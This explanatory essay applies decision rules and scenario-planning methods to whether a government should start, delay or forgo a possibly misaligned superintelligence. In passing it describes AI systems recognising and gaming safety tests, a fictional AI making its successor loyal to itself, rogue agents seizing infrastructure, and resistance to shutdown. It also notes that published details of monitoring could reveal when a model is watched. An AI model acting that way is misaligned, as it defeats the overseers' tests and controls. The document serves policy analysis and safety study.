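The government could also leave the probabilities out. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners commonly prepare for contingencies without first agreeing how likely they are. Leaving the probabilities out saves the time advisers would spend arguing about numbers, avoids false precision, and makes it harder for people to dismiss an unwelcome scenario because someone has called it unlikely.

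Planning without probabilities works best when the same option is good in every scenario. Convergence Analysis, which recommends scenario planning, accepts that a strategy may be more likely to work in some scenarios than in others, and that planners must then decide which group of scenarios is more likely. For example, the government could fund better confinement, which would help people keep control of the system, or research on making the system care more about people, which would help if they lost control. The government has little basis for dividing its money between the two without some view of how likely people are to lose control.

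Planners who leave out the numbers still make a judgement about probability when they call a scenario plausible enough to include. If they then give each scenario the same number of pages and the same amount of meeting time, readers may assume that the scenarios are equally likely, which brings back the principle of indifference without anyone having defended it. In the example, that would give "People keep control" a probability of 1/7, lower than either adviser's estimate, only because the government divided the ways of losing control into six scenarios.

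## Choosing an action across the scenarios

The government has to act before its advisers agree. Suppose it has three options: let the laboratory start the system now, delay the start while researchers try to make the system safer, or abandon the system permanently. The table shows a score for each option under three possible motives the system might have. The scores are illustrative and run from 0 for human extinction to 100 for the best outcome the government thinks possible.

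| Option | Welfare first (dominant weight) | Some weight | No weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Delay | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Forgo | 30 | 30 | 30 |

To keep the arithmetic short, the table leaves out whether the system's other aims are bounded, so "Some weight" and "No weight" each combine two of the earlier scenarios. It also omits "People keep control" for now, so it covers only cases in which the system would gain control.

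Each column describes the motives the system has today. If it already puts people first, a delay lowers the score by 20 points because people wait longer for the benefits. If it doesn't, the delay gives researchers a chance to find the fault and correct it. Forgoing the system always scores 30, because its motives make no difference if it never runs.

### Four rules for choosing

A very cautious government could use maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. The worst scores are 0 for starting now, 20 for delay and 30 for forgoing, so the government would choose forgoing. Maximin can be used without probabilities, but it also leaves them out when they are available, so the government would still choose forgoing if everyone agreed that "No weight" had one chance in a billion.

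An option's regret in a scenario is the gap between its score and the best score available in that scenario. Under minimax regret, the government picks the option whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest.

| Option | Regret in Welfare first | Regret in Some weight | Regret in No weight | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 0 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Delay | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
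| Forgo | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

Delay is the best choice under this rule. It also has the highest average score when the scenarios are weighted equally, at 53.3, compared with 50 for starting now and 30 for forgoing. Equal weighting applies the principle of indifference again, so it has the same weakness.

The government could also use probabilities without settling on exact ones. Suppose it gives "Some weight" a probability of 0.2 and calls the probability of "Welfare first" p, which leaves 0.8 − p for "No weight". The expected scores are then:

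- Start now: 100p + 10
- Delay: 60p + 28
- Forgo: 30

Starting now is better than delay only if p is above 45%, and forgoing is better than delay only if p is below about 3%. Two advisers who put p at 10% and 40% can therefore stop arguing, because delay is the best choice at both values. They would still need to settle their disagreement if their estimates were 40% and 50%, which fall on either side of the 45% threshold.

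### Adding the negative case

These results leave out "Negative weight", the scenario found in the search for gaps. Suppose the government scores it at −500 if the laboratory starts the system now, −200 after a delay and 30 if the government forgoes the system. The negative scores mean that the government considers those outcomes worse than extinction.

Forgoing is now the best choice under all three rules that don't use probability estimates. It was already the best under maximin, but including one more possibility reversed the result under the other two. The largest regrets are now 530 for starting now, 230 for delay and 70 for forgoing, and the equal-weight averages are −87.5, −10 and 30.

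Estimated probabilities make the change less abrupt. Suppose "Welfare first" has a probability of 0.5 and "Some weight" 0.2, while "No weight" and "Negative weight" share the remaining 0.3. If n is the probability of "Negative weight", the expected score is 60 − 500n for starting now and 58 − 220n for delay. Starting now is best when n is below about 0.007, delay is best between that and about 0.127, and forgoing is best above that.

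The case for starting now depends on distinguishing a 0.5% chance of a hostile superintelligence from a 1% chance, and nobody has the evidence to do that. The thresholds also depend on how bad the outcome would be. If both negative scores were ten times as large, starting now would be best only below about 0.07%, and forgoing would be best above about 1.4%.

### What the scores assume

The score of 30 for forgoing affects the answer more than the choice of rule does. When a planner averages scores, a 30 for a world without superintelligence means that this world is equal in value to a gamble with a 30% chance of the best outcome and a 70% chance of extinction. Most people would probably refuse that gamble. A government that would take the gamble only if the chance of the best outcome were at least 90% should score forgoing at 90. With "Some weight" still at 0.2 and no negative case, forgoing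 would then be at least as good as starting now for any value of p.

Forgoing scores 30 in every scenario only if nobody else builds a superintelligence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival will build one with the same motives and start it without delay. The expected scores for forgoing become 65, 40 and 15 in the first three scenarios and −235 in "Negative weight". If a short delay would not give the rival time to finish first, even maximin now picks delay, whether or not "Negative weight" is included.

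The remaining assumption is that the system would gain control. Suppose "People keep control" scores the same as "Welfare first", since people could correct a bad start. The government can then apply each adviser's earlier probabilities to all the scenarios.

| Option | Expected score, Adviser A | Expected score, Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 85 | 30 |
| Delay | 73 | 42 |
| Forgo | 30 | 30 |

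Starting now comes out 12 points ahead of delay by Adviser A's numbers and 12 points behind by Adviser B's. More arithmetic will not settle this, but much of the disagreement is about whether the off switch works, which the laboratory could investigate.

### Robust decision making

A robust option does acceptably in many scenarios, though it may be best in none. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a method for finding one, which they developed at RAND. Analysts usually predict the future and then choose the best action for it. Robust decision making runs the analysis backwards, starting from a plan and looking for the futures in which it would fail. It has four steps:

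1. The people involved in the decision agree on their goals, the options and the main uncertainties.
2. Analysts use a computer model to test each option under hundreds or thousands of different sets of assumptions.
3. They look for the conditions that separate the failures from the successes.
4. They revise the options to deal with those conditions, compare the costs, and repeat the process until they have a plan they can accept.

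In one case, RAND tested a Southern California water agency's 2005 plan, which had ignored climate change, in 200 futures. The plan failed in nearly 120 of them, where failure meant costing at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. Most of the danger came from three things happening together: at least 10% less rain and snow, less of that water seeping into the ground, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water.

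The agency then considered keeping the same plan but checking every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and acting if the gap grew too large. This cut the failures to about 30. Adding more recycling and more storage of surplus water cut them to 25, and the agency chose that version. The agency didn't need to agree on a climate forecast, and Lempert and colleagues report that even customers who doubted climate change supported the plan.

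The method can also show that the answer depends on one neglected assumption. In 2007 the US Congress debated renewing a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money at almost any other level of compensation.

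The government in the example could run a very small version of this. If it leaves out "Negative weight" for now, it can divide 100% among the other three scenarios in 66 ways, using steps of 10%. The table shows how often each option's expected score falls more than 10 points below the best option's.

| Option | Failures in 66 runs |
|---|---|
| Start now | 18 |
| Delay | 7 |
| Forgo | 52 |

Delay is the most robust of the three actions because it fails only when "Welfare first" has a probability of at least 70%. However, the 66 runs are not equally likely, so the table doesn't show that delay has a 7-in-66 chance of being a mistake. When the government adds "Negative weight", delay also has a serious weakness that the earlier runs could not have shown.

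The same problem would affect a much larger analysis. Hydrologists understand rivers well enough to build a useful model of a water supply, but nobody has a comparable model of how a superintelligence would behave. Running a model thousands of times would only explore the analysts' own assumptions. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) recommends using several models instead of one, which should help if the models leave out different things. Even without a good model, a planner can still follow the main steps, which are to take the favourite option, look for what would make it fail, and change it.

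### Keeping the option to stop

In the example, the obvious change is to let the government cancel the system after the delay if the laboratory finds something alarming. Suppose "Welfare first" has a probability of 0.5, "Some weight" 0.2, "No weight" 0.25 and "Negative weight" 0.05. A plain delay, after which the laboratory always starts the system, has an expected score of 47, compared with 35 for starting the system now and 30 for forgoing it.

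Suppose a test during the delay would catch 90% of hostile systems, and cancelling still scores 30 for the government. The expected score in "Negative weight" rises from −200 to 7, because 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 200 = 7. Delay with the right to cancel therefore scores about 57. The extra 10 points are option value, the benefit of being able to choose later with better information. Even if the test also wrongly rejected 10% of the other systems, the score would be about 54.5.

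Option value is greatest when one choice is irreversible and another is not. A government that waits a year can still start the system afterwards, but it can't go back if it starts a system that takes control. This is a good reason to wait even when starting now looks slightly better on average, if the government expects to learn something and would act on it. A delay has no option value if nobody runs useful tests during it, or if it ends on a fixed date whatever the tests show.

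The 90% detection rate is the least reliable number in this calculation. A hostile superintelligence would have a strong incentive to pass the test, and even Claude Opus 4.6 could sometimes recognise when it was being tested. If the test caught only half of hostile systems, the expected score would be about 53, which is still better than a plain delay. But a government that trusted a useless test might start a system it would otherwise have cancelled.

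A government also can't delay the whole field unless it has a way to do so. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned that society may need "the option to buy time" but lacks the technical and governance tools to slow progress deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The request makes sense even for someone who is unsure whether a slowdown will be needed, because the tools have to be built before anyone can use them.

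### Whether to build, delay or stop

Yudkowsky and Soares treat ignorance of a superintelligence's motives as a reason not to build one. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build one with anything like today's understanding or methods. Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban covering advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, so their position is closer to a very long delay than to a permanent ban.

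The first argument is about the burden of proof. Engineers who can't say whether a bridge will stand should not open it to traffic. This resembles maximin and is persuasive as long as keeping the bridge closed is tolerable. The second argument is MIRI's forecast that training will very probably produce the wrong goals. If "Welfare first" in the first table has zero probability, forgoing beats delay whenever "Some weight" has a probability below 25%. Someone who accepts only the burden-of-proof argument has much less reason to choose a permanent ban over a delay.

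Bostrom denies that it is safe not to build superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. He compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, they have 1,400 years, the life expectancy of someone who keeps a healthy 20-year-old's risk of death. Starting the system at once increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the risk that it kills everyone. That is true for any risk below about 97%.

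On the government's scale, this amounts to scoring a world without superintelligence at about 3 instead of 30. Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and those who want a ban could therefore remain even if they agreed on the risk. The 97% limit also depends heavily on the hoped-for medical advances. If superintelligence raised people's remaining years only from 40 to 60, the limit would be 33%.

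Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time and calculates how long to wait. The table shows some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk from safety work | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Start at once | Start at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
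| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is worthwhile as long as another month of safety work would save more lives than are lost to ordinary causes in that month. Bostrom's formula implies that people should start the system once the risk falls to about 19% if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, or to about 3% if it cuts the risk by half each year.

Many people would find a 19% risk of extinction appalling, and the model omits several reasons to agree with them. It counts only the interests of people alive today, so the loss of all future generations doesn't make extinction any worse. It also treats death as the worst outcome, which excludes "Negative weight". Some results are sensitive to the model's assumptions. With an initial risk of 50% and no safety progress, the best choice in the basic model is to start at once, but if people value each future year 3% less than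 the one before, the best choice is never to start. Bostrom also notes that an anti-ageing breakthrough without superintelligence could justify waiting decades longer, though he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

Bostrom does not present the model as a policy recommendation. His practical advice is to move quickly until a system exists and then be ready to pause before using it fully, because researchers can learn most when they have the real system to study. The government in the example is at the point where this pause would begin. In Bostrom's multi-stage models, the best pause often lasts from a few months to a few years. He also models a version with safety tests, where the best plan is to start the system early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance.

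RAND's "Rideout" strategy does not rely on any one course of events. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, say that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient, prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, and keep as many long-term options open as possible, rather than try to win a race to AGI or slow progress towards it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes an economic case for similar measures. If AI accidents become common, a country that reaches advanced AI second but recovers better from accidents could gain larger net benefits than the country that reached it first.

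Such measures are robust because they help whether AI arrives soon or late. They are much less useful in scenarios where a superintelligence has already taken control, since backup power stations would not stop it from taking the land they stand on. Their main value in the example would be to make "People keep control" more likely. Even with these measures, the government must still decide whether to start the system.

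Anthropic has tried to prepare for several possibilities while continuing to build AI. Its 2023 plan, which Convergence Analysis discusses, includes an intermediate case between the easy and hard ones described earlier. In this case, better safety techniques might prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, and developers would need better measurements to know that the risk was low. The same research suits all three cases, but a company that develops AI at a speed suited to the easy case could do great harm if the hard one is true.

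Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that AI's risks depend on the choices of those who build and govern it. He wants to slow down but considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay.

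The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, modelled the delay and estimated that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continued during the delay. The estimate is a fair measure of how much time the delay gave the world, but not of whether it made the next model safer, which was the delay's stated purpose.

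Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The effect is limited because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and in the same forecasting model a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days.

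Lifland wants a much longer delay. The AI Futures Project thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe with high confidence, far longer than the American lead over China, so it recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei and the AI Futures Project both favour some delay, but they disagree about how much a short delay can improve safety and whether a long one is achievable. Both questions concern the second row of the government's table.

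### Knowing too little to choose

All of these positions assume that people can tell whether an action makes things better or worse. The philosopher Hilary Greaves examined doubts about this in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*. Helping someone across a road slightly delays traffic, which may change when a couple conceives a child, and so whether that child's descendants include a tyrant. Greaves thinks this simple kind of cluelessness is harmless because there is no more reason to expect a tyrant from helping than from not helping, so the unknown effects cancel out.

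Complex cluelessness, where there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them, is harder to dismiss. Delaying superintelligence seems to be an example. It gives safety researchers more time, but Bostrom lists many ways it could backfire. Development might move to less careful companies or secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, making progress afterwards more sudden and dangerous. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again, and one that needed strict enforcement might help create a totalitarian state.

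Andreas Mogensen develops this problem in *Maximal Cluelessness*. He considers people who use a range of probabilities and may choose any option unless another is better at every probability in the range. He argues that such people, if they care about the very long run, may be unable to say that a highly effective malaria charity is a better use of money than one that grants wishes to sick children. The government could be in the same position. If its range for "Negative weight" ran from 0 to 15%, with the other probabilities as before, each of its three options would be best at some probability in the range, so the rule would permit all of them.

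One reply is to favour actions that help people learn, since they may be less clueless later. This supports delay with testing, but it doesn't fully escape the problem, because a pause could destroy options, for example by turning into a permanent ban that nobody intended. Mogensen and David Thorstad suggest another reply in *Heuristics for Clueless Agents*: people may reasonably use simple rules that ignore the distant future when making ordinary decisions. That is sensible advice for choosing a career or a charity but less helpful here, since many people care about superintelligence because of its effects on the distant future.

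Greaves and William MacAskill reply in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that some effects last unusually long. The consequences of most actions soon become impossible to trace, but extinction is permanent, so anything that clearly lowers the risk of extinction has a predictable long-run effect. This is a good answer to the worry that all effects become untraceable, but it doesn't show which actions lower the risk. People who think the future might contain more suffering than happiness could also doubt that survival is good.

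Cluelessness also gives no reason to do nothing, because leaving the decision to the laboratory has unknown effects too. The government can still look for smaller steps whose effects are easier to predict than those of a worldwide pause, such as checking whether the off switch works. The result could do harm if it made people overconfident, but the government can guard against that much more easily than it can predict the next century.

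## Using scenarios over time: exercises, signposts and track record

If the government in the example decides to delay and test the system, its reasons may stop being true while it waits. To notice in time, it can write down each assumption with a signpost, an observation chosen in advance that would show a scenario is becoming more likely or the plan needs revision. It also needs a trigger, the reading at which someone has to act, and a response that everyone involved has already agreed on. The entries in this table are invented.

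| Assumption | Signpost | Trigger | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can switch the system off | Drills in which outsiders try to keep a weaker system running | The outsiders succeed once | Extend the delay and rebuild the switch |
| Tests catch hostile systems | Share of deliberately hostile models that the tests catch | Below 90% | Extend the delay and improve the tests |
| No rival will finish first | Estimates of when a rival could start its own system | Less than six months | Open talks and reconsider the delay |

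A signpost is useful only if it is more likely in some scenarios than in others. Good behaviour in the laboratory is not a useful signpost, because a system with good values and a system waiting for a chance to take control would both behave well. A signpost also has to appear early enough for people to act on it. Both conditions are easier to meet for capabilities and safeguards than for motives, so most of the signposts in the table are things people can check without knowing the system's values.

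### Triggers in practice

Sarma and colleagues recommend matching each policy to the right kind of evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI can do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait until jobs start to disappear, though governments need years to build the programmes. They also give two example triggers for revising any plan that assumes slow progress: AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research.

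AI has probably met the first. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI translated Bun, a program with 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in less than two weeks. People would presumably have needed much longer. The example slightly favors AI, because a translation is easier to specify and check than a new product, and it is unclear how much guidance people gave.

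The second trigger is still some way off by the best available figure. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). A looser definition of automation might give a higher number.

But a planner who watched only that percentage would have missed signs that Anthropic's progress was accelerating. METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied the company for 11 weeks and estimated that it was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimated speed-up varied from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

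Anthropic had already set a trigger for this, with two conditions that Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic said in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks the company has already crossed it.

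Part of the difficulty is the threshold's wording. If AI explains 80% of a doubling, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2^0.8). Anthropic would then have reached the threshold if AI only has to be the main cause of the doubling, but not if AI alone has to double the pace. The evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. There was a similar disagreement about an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed that threshold.

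Sarma and colleagues expected this kind of trouble. They advise against treating indicators as trip wires that set off automatic responses, because AI has passed many remarkable thresholds without dramatic changes in policy, and people argue about what each one means when it arrives. They would instead use indicators to structure regular assessment. This seems too weak for an irreversible decision. A reasonable compromise is to require a decision by a fixed date once the trigger occurs, continue the delay until then, and have someone outside the laboratory judge whether the trigger has occurred.

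### Listing what a government must be able to do

Agreeing on a response is pointless if nobody can carry it out. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to computers rented from a cloud company. Officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what law would let it order a shutdown, and the answers are much the same whatever the model's values are.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) describe a method for choosing scenarios for four threats: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyber attacks. For each threat, they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. This is meant to prevent a lopsided list like the 15 national planning scenarios that the US government used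 for emergencies, 12 of which involved terrorism.

They then list 65 government capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. Raters judge whether a capability applies in each scenario, whether the government could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also score how well it would work and how much it would harm others. The scenarios are not assigned probabilities.

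A government can apply several decision rules to the same capability ratings. Under most of the rules in a pilot, the top capabilities were mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, so a government could start on these before deciding how cautious to be. The exception was a rule that counted only decisive actions. Under that rule, containing a deployed model ranked first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in 4%. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities rated had no substitute, so lacking any one of them could ruin the response.

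The pilot covered only those 13 capabilities, the research team did the rating, and no capability had more than two ratings. Mengesha and colleagues rightly treat the rankings as tentative. Like RAND's Rideout measures, the method helps little once a superintelligence has taken control.

### Rehearsing an attack by an unknown actor

RAND has tried out such responses in a series of exercises called Day After AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and advised the president. Of the 50 places, 17 went to current or former government officials and the rest to analysts.

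In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

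In the first turn, participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

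Participants therefore looked for "no-regret" actions that would make sense whoever was responsible. They chose to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In the second turn, all four groups wanted to counterattack but did not know what would work. Their options ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. The groups also wanted to understand the AI's psychology so they could communicate with it.

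The attacker's identity was a more important unknown than its motives. The agents were already doing enormous damage, so participants had good reason to resist them whatever their motives. Motives would matter more for deciding whether to negotiate.

The main conclusions were that the United States needs the ability to analyse AI systems and attribute attacks quickly, backups for critical infrastructure, and a response plan written before the crisis. Participants also wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second turn, which is a good reason to prepare early.

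*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, larger series, which had ten exercises and 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants' recommendations depended on whether they thought AI had transformed biological threats or only amplified them, and on whether they thought it was better to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them. Their top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which is a robust choice even for someone who doubts the scenario because it would also help against a natural pandemic.

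### The record of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is the best test so far of a detailed narrative scenario, because it contains many checkable predictions. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) drew on trends, war games and expert feedback to write it one period at a time. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. Their single most likely year for AGI was 2027, but their median dates were somewhat later.

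*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and has two endings. In the "race" ending, a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone. This ending depends on the assumption that the leading AI has goals of its own and can pass them on. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) quotes a passage in which the system Agent-4 works out how to make its successor loyal to Agent-4. The "slowdown" ending leads to a carefully managed future, and depends on the assumption that developers who take more time can build systems that do what people intend. The two endings are close to the example's "No weight, open-ended" and "People keep control" scenarios, respectively. The story doesn't explore the other five.

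Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026) reports that the linguist Emily Bender called AI 2027 "Big Tech fan fiction" and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science". They have a point, since a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. But unlike most fiction, AI 2027 includes figures that can prove wrong.

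The AI Futures Project checked the scenario's 2025 predictions early in 2026. The table gives some results from its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a coding benchmark, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
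| Lead over the nearest US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI advancing from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same events would come 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. The 65% depends on how one combines the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, and a plain average of all 15 would have given 75%.

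The group's timelines lengthened during 2025 and then shortened. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR's study, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. Three months before that update, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of this happening by November. They now expect AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

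Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks they have moved too far. METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research, but progress from there to superintelligence might depend on things such as collecting data in other fields. Tadepalli also suspects that some of the acceleration comes from extra computing power for experiments. The first objection is stronger, because even perfect evidence about AI research would not show how far the results carry over to everything else.

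By December 2026, MIT Technology Review's analysis found the scenario largely right about the leading companies' revenue, data-centre spending, power use, hacking and coding, but badly wrong in its social, economic and regulatory forecasts. The scenario may still have done better than most alternatives. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

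None of this shows which ending is more likely. The two endings start from roughly the same premises, so a correct prediction about revenue, coding or data centres supports both equally and is no reason to trust the race ending in particular. *AI 2027* has predicted capabilities well and society poorly, and its predictions about a superintelligence's motives have not yet been tested.

### Does scenario planning improve decisions?

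Whether scenario planning improves decisions is a separate question from whether the scenarios are accurate, because readers can prepare well using an inaccurate scenario and get nothing useful from an accurate one. Shell's use of scenarios is the best-known success, but it does not settle the question. People remember it because an oil shock followed, and a company willing to try an unusual method may have been well run anyway.

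Scenario planning has also had clear failures. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of influenza, which topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The pandemic that came was COVID-19, which was close to what planners had expected, but they had not prepared for a disease that people without symptoms could spread. An official review recommended considering a wider range of scenarios, but more scenarios can also cause problems. The experts in Tetlock's study, for example, gave probabilities that added up to more than 1.

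Even good scenarios and forecasts often go unused. Sarma and colleagues suggest this is partly because a forecast such as "a 20% chance" doesn't show whether any available action would change the odds. They recommend conditional forecasts, such as how soon an AI capability would arrive with and without a treaty. The Southern California water agency's analysis linked possible futures to actions, and the agency changed its plan as a result, although the evidence that the new plan is better comes from the same model that recommended it.

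The RAND exercises produced useful lists of missing capabilities, but nobody has shown that the participants would now handle a crisis better. A good test would randomly assign similar teams to prepare with scenarios or in some other way, then give them all a crisis that none of the scenarios described. Smith and colleagues plan a less strict test, in which later groups would face the attack with extra tools, such as rapid attribution, to see how much the tools help.

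The case for scenario planning is reasonable but modest. It can reveal gaps in a plan with little effort, but it has not proved reliable enough for a government to start a superintelligence because its plan held up in every scenario on a list.

### When forecasts change what they describe

Scoring forecasts is also difficult because forecasts affect events. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip grows at a steady rate. The industry adopted it as a target, and Gordon Moore himself said it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A warning can instead prevent what it predicts. If *AI 2027* persuaded governments to slow down, its race ending would not come true because the warning had worked. It could also persuade a government that a race is under way and that it needs to win.

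Stories about AI can influence AI more directly, by ending up in training data. Tice and colleagues tested this by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and varying only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary data and another on the same data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

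The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with one aligned and one misaligned option. They based the questions on AI safety articles and textbooks, and took at least one from *AI 2027*. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the questions based on articles, but not those in the questions based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any further training.

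| Text about AI in the training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The extra stories of bad behaviour made no difference on the textbook questions, which are the better test. The stories of good behaviour had a large effect on both sets of questions. Removing most discussion of AI also helped, which suggests that what people have already written about AI makes models somewhat worse. But the filter removed neutral discussion as well as hostile discussion, so we can't attribute the result to frightening stories alone.

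All four models then received the same training to be helpful and safe. When prompted to behave well, the model that had been trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned option 9% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model that had been trained on text about badly behaved AIs also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove.

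These models were small, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world. Tice and colleagues also did not use the reinforcement learning that leading developers rely on, and that training might weaken the effect, as later training did in OpenAI's experiment. The results are a weak reason to stop publishing scenarios about hostile AI, especially since people need them for planning, but a better reason to publish more stories in which an AI considers doing harm and decides against it, as in many of the successful documents.

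Planners should be more careful with the details of their safeguards. Tice and colleagues warn that detailed discussion of how people monitor models' reasoning could help a model infer when someone is watching. The government in the example could safely publish its seven scenarios, but it should keep the design of its tests out of the system's training data.
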